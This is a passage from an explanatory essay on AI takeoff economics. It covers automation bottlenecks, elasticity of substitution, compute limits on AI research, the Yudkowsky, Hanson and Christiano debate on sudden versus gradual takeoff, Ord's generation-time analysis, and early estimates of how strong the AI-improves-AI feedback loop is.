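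*GATE* omits some of the loops that matter most for a singularity. Technology outside AI does not respond to AI research, so the model has no counterpart to the term for other research in the condition above. Its developers left out this loop partly because it would often make consumption infinite, and a planner cannot choose the best of several infinite futures. A software explosion also cannot happen on its own in the model. According to Potlogea and Ho, software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by roughly 1,000% in the same year.

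Other simplifications make growth too fast. Digital workers in the model can replace people in every task, although physical work would also require robots. Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025) puts growth during automation at 2 to 20 times the historical rate of about 3% a year, and advises against treating the results as precise forecasts.

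## Bottlenecks that slow or stop the acceleration

The finding that 13% automation could be enough for explosive growth depends on AI and people being able to replace each other easily. If they can't, weak links hold back everything else. Conversable Economist connects this idea with the O-ring, a rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The economist Michael Kremer named a model of production after the seal.

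### What unlimited output of some tasks is worth

The usual formula for weak links assumes a constant elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), between tasks. Total output Y depends on the output of each task, Y1, Y2 and so on:

Y^((σ − 1)/σ) = a1 × Y1^((σ − 1)/σ) + a2 × Y2^((σ − 1)/σ) + …

Here a1, a2 and so on are constants that reflect how important each task is. At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is −1, which gives

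1/Y = a1/Y1 + a2/Y2 + …

This works like a journey in several stages, where each term is the time that one stage takes. If a stage takes 2% of the journey, even infinite speed on that stage saves only 2% of the time. A task's share of total spending, s, corresponds to a stage's share of the time, and unlimited output of the task multiplies total output by 1/(1 − s). Software is about 2% of American GDP, so *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calculates that free and unlimited software would make the economy about 2% richer.

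For any elasticity below one, the multiplier is 1/(1 − s) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ).

| Elasticity | Tasks worth 2% of the economy | Tasks worth a third | Tasks worth 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.007 | 1.14 | 2.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 1,000 |

At an elasticity of one, no task is essential any more, and unlimited output of a single task makes total output infinite.

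Jones and Tonetti use a third as a rough value for all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer. With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, unlimited cognitive work would raise output by just under a fifth. But this assumes that the number of people doing other work stays the same. If all the displaced workers moved into the remaining jobs and were as productive as the people already in them, the same formula would give a gain of almost a half.

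The evidence for a low elasticity comes partly from studies of how easily capital replaces labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many such studies with an average of 0.3, and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. These are upper limits for σ, because companies also respond to higher wages by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are. The share of business income earned by computers also suggests a low elasticity. It fell from a peak of about 4.3% around 2000 to about 3% now. Computing power has grown enormously, but its price fell faster than companies found uses for more of it.

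### What automation contributed in the past

A weak link disappears when a machine takes over the task. Jones and Tonetti measured how much this has contributed to American growth, using official data on output, capital and labour from 1950 to 2023 for private business as a whole, and also studied agriculture and four narrower industries. No statistical agency records which tasks machines do, so they used ChatGPT's research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks in each sector that already existed in 1950, and to estimate how far companies had automated each one in different years. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did in a typical year.

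Productivity in private business grew by 1.2% a year, after subtracting the contributions of additional capital and labour. To divide this growth between machines and people, Jones and Tonetti assume that companies tend to automate the tasks that take the most labour. They defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as solving complex equations, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking.

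Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. People's own improvement and all other sources together added roughly nothing. This excludes the effect of better education, which the official data count as additional labour. Jones and Tonetti guess that a graduate today would not be much better than one in 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer.

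They then calculate that at least 87% of productivity growth in private business since 1950 would have disappeared if machines had improved just as fast but had taken over no new tasks. The tasks that machines did in 1950 would have become so cheap that machines' share of income would have fallen to almost zero, instead of rising to 42%. Making those tasks even cheaper would have added little to growth. Freezing automation in 1987 would have removed at least 50% of later growth in retail and software, 57% in motor vehicles and 20% in computers.

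With an elasticity of 0.1, the 87% falls to 57%. The result is more sensitive to the estimates from ChatGPT. If the true rate of automation was half the estimate, machines' minimum advantage over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the method could no longer show that automation drove most of the growth. In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the weak link in their results.

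### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future with a model in which automation leads to more automation. The economy spends a constant share of its output on research, which improves machines much more than people. Companies automate a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a worker, and the extra output pays for more research. The returns to research, r, are one third, as in the economy-wide estimates.

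In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern, and machines keep their advantage of 3.6 points a year. Annual growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, income is 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. It makes almost no difference over the next 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or people keep 3% of tasks forever.

In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, which gives them an advantage of 9.5 points a year. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. This case is counterfactual from the start because growth begins at 4.2%, about twice the actual American rate.

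Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in one number, with an explosion if it is above one. It is 0.95 in the first simulation and about 2 in the second. They approximate it as

(0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) ÷ 3%

where x is the share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5% is the assumed yearly improvement in people's own productivity, and 3% is the initial growth of total output. With σ at 0.3, the number reaches one when x is about 1.75%. The estimated rate is 1.7%, far too close to the threshold for a measure based on ChatGPT to settle which side the economy is on. The answer matters little for the next few decades, because an economy near the threshold accelerates very slowly. In the long run, though, even an economy just below it would reach growth of 19% a year if the population kept growing by 1%.

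These figures are preliminary and come from the March 2026 version. In the January draft, income in 2060 was 19% above the steady path instead of 13%. According to the blog Bayesian Investor, the elasticity is 0.2 in a newer version from May, and growth in the faster simulation reaches 13% by 2040. Slides that Jones presented in May also show this 13% growth, along with slightly faster growth in the simulation that continues the past.

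### Whether automation will keep to its old pace

Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because general-purpose robots could match a typical worker by about 2030. The elasticity would then matter little, since the remaining weak links would be things like energy rather than human labour. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that can learn many different tasks.

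If people did 19% of tasks in 2023, this forecast of 1% by 2030 would require machines to take over about a third of the remaining tasks every year, roughly twenty times the estimated historical rate. Bayesian Investor bases the forecast mainly on the rapid increase in the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR, and assumes that this progress will carry over to physical work. Even if it does, companies would have to build enough robots to replace most workers.

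Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model improve machines at all tasks together. In reality, the tasks that hold back output become expensive, so companies have strong reasons to direct research at them. This is a good reason to expect bottlenecks to shrink, but companies had the same incentive throughout the past seventy years, and the estimated rate of automation stayed near 2% a year or below. The objection therefore depends on AI making more tasks possible to automate, so that the same incentive has a larger effect now.

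Coey also points out that the model has no separate feedback loop for AI. It treats all ideas alike, so better AI software cannot speed up AI research more than other research. It also lacks digital workers, whose number could grow through investment and relieve the shortage of human labour. *GATE*, which has such workers, produces much faster growth despite its bottlenecks. Coey accepts that these changes are much easier to suggest than to model.

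### How fast automation has to be

Davidson and colleagues' conclusion that sufficiently fast automation can overcome bottlenecks raises the question of how fast is sufficient. The task model that Jones and Tonetti use gives an answer. Let u be the share of tasks that people still do, which is 1 − f. However many machines there are, output cannot exceed a ceiling proportional to

L × u^(−1/(1 − σ))

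where L is the number of workers. The ceiling rises as u falls, because the same workers can concentrate on fewer tasks. If u falls by x% a year and nothing else changes, the ceiling rises by about x/(1 − σ)% a year. To keep people from becoming a bottleneck, the ceiling has to rise at least as fast as the amount of work that machines can do. With gM as the growth rate of that work, the condition is

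x ≥ (1 − σ) × gM

For each 1% increase in the work that machines can do, the share of tasks left to people has to fall by at least (1 − σ)%. The harder it is to substitute one task for another, the faster automation has to be.

At an elasticity of 0.5, each doubling of machines' work requires the share of tasks left to people to fall by about 29%. If people start with 20% of tasks, they can keep at most 14% after one doubling, 10% after two and 5% after four. At an elasticity of 0.3, the share has to fall by about 38% each time. Explosive growth requires these falls to come ever faster, so a steady rate of automation is not enough. At the historical automation rate of 1.7% a year and an elasticity of 0.3, the ceiling can rise by only about 2.4% a year.

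The condition eventually fails if even one essential task always needs people. Once machines do all the other tasks, u stops falling, x is zero and the ceiling stops rising. Growth then depends on how quickly people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. Their examples of tasks that people may keep for at least several decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building.

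The economy could still grow a great deal before it reached this limit. With Jones and Tonetti's figures for 2023 and an elasticity of 0.3, if people permanently kept 3% of tasks, everyone worked on those tasks, and machines did the rest without limit, the economy could eventually produce about 18 times as much as today. Growing at 30% a year, it would reach that level in about eleven years.

Whether the last human tasks slow the acceleration also depends on what they are for. Bayesian Investor argues that care for dementia patients and professional sport may remain human without holding back the expansion of industry. A permanent human task in building chips or power plants would stop machines from building more machines, while a shortage of carers would only limit how much better off people became.

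### Computing power for experiments

AI research has its own weak links. Cunningham and colleagues point to data, human judgement about what to try, and the compute needed to run AI researchers, test new ideas and train the final models. A shortage of any of these could weaken the software loop as AI improves, even if the loop was strong enough to accelerate at first. Data may be the least serious limit, since some research suggests that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data.

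The formula for weak links also applies to research. Suppose experiments account for two-thirds of the research budget, the weight that Ho and Whitfill gave to compute, and researchers account for the rest. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, then with a fixed set of chips, even an unlimited number of AI researchers would increase research effort by only 50%. If the elasticity is one or more, there is no such limit.

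Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity. They used data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to examine how these companies combined compute and staff as the relative cost of the two changed. Counting all research compute gives an elasticity of about 2.6, which would mean that AI researchers could largely make up for a fixed number of chips.

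Whitfill and Wu's second estimate measures compute by how many experiments it can run at the scale of the leading models. These models grew very quickly, so the same compute was enough for fewer and fewer such experiments. On this measure the elasticity is about zero, which means that adding researchers without adding compute would barely speed up research. Data from four companies cannot show which measure is right. That depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments about what will work in a large model.

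Small experiments can miss the most important advances. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms had made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To re-examine it, Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models and measured how much each had contributed (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). The innovations they tested explained less than a tenfold gain. Based on other research, they estimated that further innovations explained less than another factor of ten, leaving the total gain under 100-fold.

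Most of the missing gain came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and an older design, the LSTM, at different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of compute. Extrapolating this trend to the largest models brings the total gain to about 7,000-fold. Many of the other innovations they tested helped about equally at every size.

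Past measurements of algorithmic progress therefore include gains that appeared only because compute was also growing. An estimate of r based on those gains is too high for a software explosion on a fixed set of chips. The correction might be smaller for a company that already has enormous amounts of compute when it stops adding chips, since it could immediately use a discovery that works only at large scale. But it might need large experiments to find one, and it could run only a few of those.

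AI researchers might learn more from their experiments by choosing better ones and making fewer mistakes. This would help most if human judgement is now the main limit, and less if the best experiments are simply expensive.

### Progress that stays narrow

AI research might accelerate without making AI much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as finding more efficient algorithms, from the broad capabilities that most of the economy needs. The software loop only requires better algorithms to make AI better at finding further algorithms. AI's broad capabilities may depend much less on algorithmic efficiency.

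Suppose each 1% gain in efficiency raises AI's ability to do AI research by 1% but its broad abilities by only 0.1%. A thousandfold gain in efficiency would then make AI a thousand times better at AI research but only twice as good at everything else. Tests of AI research would show explosive progress even though employers would see only moderate progress.

The narrowness could also stop the loop itself. AI might become very good at optimising computer code, where it can quickly check whether a change worked, but remain poor at inventing new designs or deciding which problem to work on. Once the easy optimisations ran out, people would again be the bottleneck in AI research.

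How serious this bottleneck is depends on how much skill at research carries over to other work. A system that became much better at research in general would probably also become better at engineering and management. For other skills, it might need data that only real work can provide, such as records of how patients respond to treatment. Cunningham and colleagues note that higher economic output could pay for collecting more data. Progress would then depend partly on the slower feedback loops through the wider economy again.

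### Organisations that take time to change

Companies may take years to use abilities that AI already has. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* gives electricity as an example. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of mechanical power in the American economy until 1920. Electric lighting and personal computers each took about 30 years to reach half of households.

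Jobs can also change more slowly than the tasks within them. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones points out that there are now more radiologists and that they earn more. Reading scans is only one of their tasks, and automating it can make the others more valuable. Self-driving cars have also been slow to arrive. The American military's research agency held a successful desert race for them more than 20 years ago, in 2005.

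In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They hold this view even though they call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They do not assume that such automation would lead to superintelligence. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. In an overview of the debate about AI and work, Tawil places Narayanan and Kapoor among those who expect AI to replace and complement workers gradually, over several decades or longer.

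The history of electricity supports this argument for hospitals, factories and government offices, which have to retrain staff, reorganise work and satisfy regulators. It is weaker evidence about AI companies, which already have the computers, build the tools they use and can replace old software within days. OpenAI, for example, rapidly shifted research compute towards its own coding tools. Slow adoption elsewhere would reduce the revenue that pays for new chips, but it would do little to stop a software loop inside a company that already had enough chips.

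## What would make a takeoff sudden

Bottlenecks affect how fast growth accelerates and how long it can continue, but neither they nor the feedback loops make it jump. In the software loop with r at 1.25, where the first doubling takes four months and the singularity comes after 31, the growth rate rises by only about 15% with each doubling. A year before the singularity, software is about 110 times as efficient as at the start, and a month before, it is about 28 million times as efficient. The rise is extremely steep but continuous, and anyone who had timed the first few doublings could have predicted the later ones. When growth jumps in the economists' simulations, it is because the simulations start with AI taking over a large share of tasks at once. A discontinuous takeoff needs some further assumption of this kind.

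### Where a jump could come from

Some systems need all their parts before they work at all. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* gives the example of a complete simulation of a human brain. A simulation that was 99% complete would presumably have far less than 99% of a brain's abilities, and finishing the last part would seem to produce them all at once. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a similar case, in which one key insight turns "mere brute-force pattern matchers" into true intelligence.

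Progress could also jump if few breakthroughs remain. If all the remaining breakthroughs are equally large, each covers half the remaining distance when two are left, but only 2% when fifty are left. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* counts three major approaches in the history of AI and perhaps thirty breakthroughs of a decent size, and treats fewer than ten more as "few". These counts are imprecise because there is no settled definition of a breakthrough.

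A takeoff could also be sudden if chips are already plentiful when the right software arrives, known as a hardware overhang. The developer of the first system as capable as a person could then run a huge number of copies as soon as it was finished. This is quite plausible, since Eth and Davidson estimate that a company can run hundreds of thousands of copies of a model it has just trained. But the company could have run a similar number of copies of the previous model, so the new copies produce a jump only if the previous model was much less useful. The disagreement between Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano is largely about how likely such a gap between models is.

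### Yudkowsky: returns on reinvested intelligence

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) starts with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that resulted from each neutron. The reaction levelled off when k was below one and grew exponentially when k was above one.

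Yudkowsky asks the same question about intelligence. He wants to know how much further improvement an AI gains from each improvement it makes to itself. If the equivalent of k is below one, the process fizzles out. If it is slightly above one, the economy speeds up gradually as AI takes on more of the work. If it is far above one, an AI could improve enormously by rewriting its software or acquiring more computers, without waiting for new chip factories.

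The main reason for expecting large returns comes from human evolution. Natural selection got from early hominids to modern humans without each step taking far longer than the one before, which suggests that better brains did not become drastically harder to find. People then developed science and industry without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could reinvest its gains in making itself larger and faster.

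An AI would not have to outdo everyone at everything, as Good's machine does, to start an intelligence explosion. Natural selection has no foresight, yet it produced human intelligence over the course of perhaps 10^30 to 10^40 organisms. Yudkowsky guesses that an explosion could start with an AI well short of a sped-up version of the mathematician John von Neumann. But AI might contribute little to its own design until it can do computer science about as well as people, in which case human researchers would have to bring it that far.

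Yudkowsky leans towards an intelligence explosion inside a single project. The project that discovers the decisive algorithm might keep it secret, or the algorithm might work only with that project's system design. A project seven days ahead of its nearest rival could gain an unbeatable lead if most of the progress came at the end. In a deliberately extreme version, a trick leads to superintelligence five seconds after its discovery, and no rival is likely to find it in that time.

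The gains would spread more widely if AI systems were similar enough to exchange improvements. Developers would then earn more by selling an improvement than by keeping it to themselves. Lagging developers could also catch up cheaply, as China has done by importing existing technology. Yudkowsky concedes that chess programs improved faster once programmers shared their code, and that this makes a widely shared takeoff easier to imagine.

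Hanson objects that a sudden takeoff would require one small team to become better at innovation, or at theft, than the rest of the world together, including all other AI systems, within days to months. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage in which he gives 15 reasons for doubt. He argues, for example, that the overall design of AI systems had mattered only modestly in 60 years of research, that better algorithms seemed to follow from better hardware, and that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. Muehlhauser considers Hanson one of the best-informed critics of the idea, but agrees with a reader that the studies behind these claims are much less conclusive than the passage makes them sound.

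Later evidence counts against the claim about design, since a single design, the transformer, brought most of the gain in training efficiency that Gundlach and colleagues studied. The transformer's later history fits Hanson's view better. Its inventors at Google published it, competitors adopted it, and its advantage grew gradually as models became larger. A company that made a comparable discovery today might well keep it secret, but would need enough chips to benefit from it.

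### Hanson: small innovations and new growth modes

Hanson's own view starts from how "lumpy" innovation is, meaning how much of it comes in a few large pieces. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson points out that the most cited papers receive only a small fraction of all citations, a pattern that is much the same in every academic field. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives also rose fairly smoothly after about 1800, and the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total gain. Big ideas usually need many small ones before they work well, which evens out progress. Hanson accepts that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was a lump, but considers it no larger than others in 70 years of computing.

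Lumpiness matters because it determines how much warning people get. Suppose human-level AI takes 200 years on average. If it depends on a single discovery that could come at any time, there is a 0.5% chance of it each year until it happens. If it depends on a hundred equal discoveries made one after another, it will probably take roughly 180 to 220 years, and there is almost no chance of it arriving in the next five.

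The evidence on citations is indirect, since a paper's influence on other papers is a poor measure of how much it improved a machine. Even when progress is smooth, it warns only people who know how much more is needed. In the same interview, Hanson put human-level AI at least a century away, which already looks much too long. He based that forecast on experienced researchers' sense of how much work remained, so the mistake does not show that innovation is lumpier than he believed.

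Hanson nevertheless expects very fast growth, because growth across the whole economy has sped up before. His *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998) divides two million years of world output into successive growth modes based on hunting, farming and industry. In each mode, output increased by a factor of a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than in the one before.

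Growing 300-fold takes about eight doublings. At 20 years per doubling, that is about 165 years, so on this pattern the industrial mode should be nearing its end. If the next mode were a hundred times faster, output would double about every ten weeks, and eight doublings would take less than two years. This fits Hanson's remark, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, that another transition might plausibly follow "within a year or two". Hanson expects the next transition itself to take about a decade, long enough for ordinary testing of large computer systems to reveal problems.

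A switch between growth modes is more abrupt when the new mode is a better substitute for the old one. In Hanson's estimates, farming substituted well for hunting, so that transition was sharp, while industry complemented farming and the transition was smoother. If weak links keep AI dependent on human work, the next transition should be more like the one from farming to industry.

The argument's main weakness is that three modes provide only two transitions. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* asks what rule of inference justifies extending such a trend to AI, and Hanson himself writes that the data "weakly" suggest a new mode. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published a study that instead treats the same history as one long acceleration, in which the economy doubled faster on average as it grew.

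Christiano's essay *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0: about 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20 years. The long decline in doubling times looks more like a steady acceleration than a single switch from farming to industry, although the early figures are rough and the acceleration stopped around 1975. Under either interpretation, the past offers little support for a sudden leap in the level of output. The dispute is over whether the growth rate would change gradually or within a decade.

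### Christiano: a slightly worse version first

Christiano thinks AI could improve itself explosively, but expects no jump at the start because too many people will be trying to profit from each stage. *Takeoff speeds* argues that anyone who could raise the money for an AI able to take over the world could have built a weaker one six months earlier with half the money. The weaker one would already have transformed the economy and earned enormous profits. Christiano therefore expects AI to pass the doubling test.

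The standard counterexample is the difference between people and chimpanzees. Chimpanzee brains have much the same parts as human brains, but chimpanzees have built far less than a tenth of the technology humans have. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for building technology, whereas companies will try to make AI useful at every stage. Yudkowsky replies that a fairly small change to a brain still unlocked many abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting for.

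Christiano's answer explains why evolution might have produced a jump that companies would avoid. It doesn't rule out a jump in AI, because companies can only sell the useful intermediate systems they find. So far they have found many. When he debated Yudkowsky in 2021, Christiano predicted that a series of poor coding assistants, each slightly better than the last, would speed up programming considerably before any takeoff. This is roughly what has happened. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff.

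A threshold in the feedback loop is a harder problem for Christiano. A reactor with a k of 0.999 is almost identical to one with a k of 1.001, but the chain reaction keeps growing only in the second. There is still some warning before the threshold. If a steady source feeds neutrons into a pile, the number of neutrons settles at 1/(1 − k) times the number the source supplies in each round of fission. That is 100 times at a k of 0.99 and 1,000 times at 0.999. The economic models behave the same way when the sum of their feedback loops approaches one.

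The warning is less helpful when the steps are large. Fermi calculated that the pile would reach the threshold between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, and then had a control rod pulled out a few inches at a time. As Yudkowsky points out, nobody understands AI well enough to make such a calculation for it. A company that trained each model with ten times as much computing power as the last could go from well below the threshold to well above it in one step.

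### The time each round takes

Each model in a series takes time to build, but the usual equations treat improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain immediately helped produce the next. Ord points out that real feedback loops go in rounds. If a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the howl gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to cross the gap. In AI, a round can take months or years. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that a singularity depends mainly on how quickly this time shrinks.

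Suppose capability, A, starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² a year. If growth is continuous, A reaches infinity after exactly one year. If growth instead comes in yearly steps, with A² added at the end of each year, A is 2 after the first year, 6 after the second, 42 after the third, 1,806 after the fourth and 3,263,442 after the fifth.

A loop with a fixed generation time cannot produce a singularity, however large the gains, because by any given date it has completed a finite number of rounds, each adding a finite amount. Growth is still faster than exponential, since capability doubles in the first year, triples in the second and rises sevenfold in the third. Continuous equations need an unusual formula to produce faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity, but rounds of fixed length produce it whenever the gains rise more than in proportion to capability.

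A singularity requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Ord proves that one occurs if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- the generation times add up to a finite total, and
- the gains in capability add up to infinity.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. If each round takes 12 months divided by its number (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the total time has no limit, so there is no singularity, however large the gains are. If the first round takes 12 months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, gaining one unit of capability per round is enough to pass every level within two years. Even gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on would be enough, but gains of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on would not, because they never add up to more than 2.

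### Solomonoff's model with a minimum

Solomonoff's model from the 1980s meets both conditions. Computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research. Once AI does the research, each doubling also doubles the speed of research, which halves the time to the next doubling. The doublings then take two years, one year, six months and so on, so computing speed reaches infinity after four years.

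Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month.

| Doubling | Time it takes, no minimum (months) | Time it takes, one-month minimum (months) | Total time with the minimum (months) | Speed compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 | 24 | 24 | 2 |
| 2nd | 12 | 12 | 36 | 4 |
| 3rd | 6 | 6 | 42 | 8 |
| 4th | 3 | 3 | 45 | 16 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 1.5 | 46.5 | 32 |
| 6th | 0.75 | 1 | 47.5 | 64 |
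| 7th | 0.375 | 1 | 48.5 | 128 |
| 17th | about 16 minutes | 1 | 58.5 | 131,072 |

The two versions are identical for the first 46.5 months. The next doubling would take about three weeks without the minimum, but with it, that doubling and every later one take a month. Growth is exponential from then on, so there is no singularity. It is still fast, because twelve doublings a year amount to a 4,096-fold increase.

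The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the singularity in the original model does not require speed to keep doubling. If the second generation of machines is 4 times as fast as the first, the third 9 times and the fourth 16 times, and so on, the rounds add up to about 39 months. If they are 2, 3 and 4 times as fast, the total time grows without limit. All versions leave out the extra researchers and money that each improvement in chips has required, so even the first 46.5 months are optimistic.

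In this example each round produces one doubling, so the generation time equals the doubling time. In general they differ, and Ord warns against confusing them. In the earlier example with yearly rounds, the average doubling time falls from 12 months in the first year to about one month in the fifth, even though each round still takes a year. A minimum generation time therefore rules out a singularity, but growth becomes exponential only if each round also multiplies capability by about the same amount.

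Ord considers this combination quite plausible. In his account, AI first improves exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the research, each round of improvement gets shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential, which could look just like the run-up to a singularity. Once the rounds can get no shorter, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate, until capability approaches some ceiling.

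### What sets the minimum

The loops through which AI can improve AI run at very different speeds. In Ord's examples, redesigning a scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools, can take seconds. Finding a better method for the main training run takes months. Developing a successor to the process that prints the finest patterns on today's chips could take decades. The fast loops probably soon stop producing gains, because an AI that keeps redesigning its own scaffold is still using the same model.

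Suppose developing a new model takes six months, two for research and four for training. If AI did the research instantly, development would still take four months. To shorten it further, developers have to speed up training. More efficient algorithms make that possible, and Eth and Davidson have considered an AI that keeps reducing its successors' training time this way. But developers can also use the efficiency to train a larger model, which gives them a better system without shortening development. Experiments impose a similar limit when researchers have to train a large model to learn how one behaves.

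The Chicago pile shows how a few slow steps can hold back a whole chain reaction. Each fission caused an average of 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. About 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, and without them the average would have been 0.9946, too low for the reaction to grow. Yudkowsky notes that if the neutrons that emerged immediately had been enough to bring the average to 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times faster.

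AI research could resemble either case. If the software loop is strong enough to accelerate on its own, training and experiments limit the pace. If growth becomes explosive only with better chips and more investment, as in some versions of Davidson and colleagues' model, the pace depends on how quickly companies can design chips and build factories.

Ord stresses that none of these limits makes the process safe. If AI made research ten times faster and the growth curve kept its shape, the world would still go through ten years of AI progress every year.

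### Jumps that only outsiders see

A smooth process inside a company can look discontinuous from outside. Suppose a company releases a model every six months. If capability also doubles every six months, each release is twice as capable as the last. If the doubling time then falls to one month, the next release is 64 times as capable as the one before. The company's staff see six doublings in a row, while customers and governments see a single 64-fold improvement after a series of twofold ones. They would be even more surprised if the company had kept its best models for its own research.

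Faster doubling also widens the gap between competitors. A rival three months behind has about 71% of the leader's capability if capability doubles every six months, but only 12.5% if it doubles every month. One project could therefore pull far ahead without a secret breakthrough. A seven-day lead, as in Yudkowsky's scenario, gives an advantage of less than 20% with monthly doublings, but a 128-fold advantage with daily ones. If each generation took at least a few weeks, it would be much harder for one project to overtake a close rival, unless each generation brought a very large gain.

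Some apparent singularities come from the choice of measure. If an AI fails at one task in 100, then one in 1,000, and finally none, the average number of tasks between failures goes from 100 to 1,000 to infinity, while its success rate only rises from 99% to 99.9% to 100%. Ord notes that METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete behaves similarly. It could become infinite when an AI was perfectly reliable at a limited range of work, even if the AI still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning.

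Rising growth rates are not enough to identify a singularity either. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that, and the pattern continued, it would rise about 310-fold in a year. This is faster than exponential growth but never leads to a singularity. To predict what comes next, outsiders would also need to know how long each generation takes and whether that time is getting shorter. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

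## What measurements show so far

AI companies already use AI to improve AI, so researchers can try to measure the software loop directly instead of inferring its strength from chess engines and image recognition. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from public data and concluded that the loop was not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but seemed to be getting stronger.

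### What one point of capability has to be worth

The estimate traces a gain through one cycle of the loop, in which more research makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

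Suppose research effort rises by 1%.

1. With returns to research of about 1, algorithms become 1% more efficient.
2. Models trained with 2.7 times as much compute score about 6.5 points higher. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms help as much as more compute, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.
3. If each point raises research effort by 15%, then 0.065 points raise it by about 1%, as much as the original increase.

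The threshold is therefore about 15% per point. Above it, each gain in research effort leads to a larger one, even with no additional people or chips. With r for the returns to research and e for the proportional gain in research effort per point, the condition is

r × e × 6.5 > 1

Almost no direct evidence exists on e. Cunningham and colleagues look at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, and Opus 4.8. At the start of that period it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster, and a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues found that it slowed experienced programmers down. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a survey in which its staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A gain of 9% per point, compounded over 16 points, would produce that fourfold increase, while 15% per point would produce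 a more than ninefold increase.

At 9% per point, a 1% increase in research effort leads to further increases of just under 0.6% and then about 0.3%, and the total levels off at about 2.3%. The loop would more than double the effect of adding people and chips, but it would not accelerate by itself.

### Why fourfold is probably too high

Anthropic did not publish the survey question, and "productivity" can mean several things. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes two measures. The first is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. The second is how much faster people would have to work without AI to be equally useful. For example, an engineer might use AI to make ten charts in an hour that would have taken four hours by hand. If only two of the charts mattered, the first measure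 would show a fourfold gain, while the second would show no gain or even a loss.

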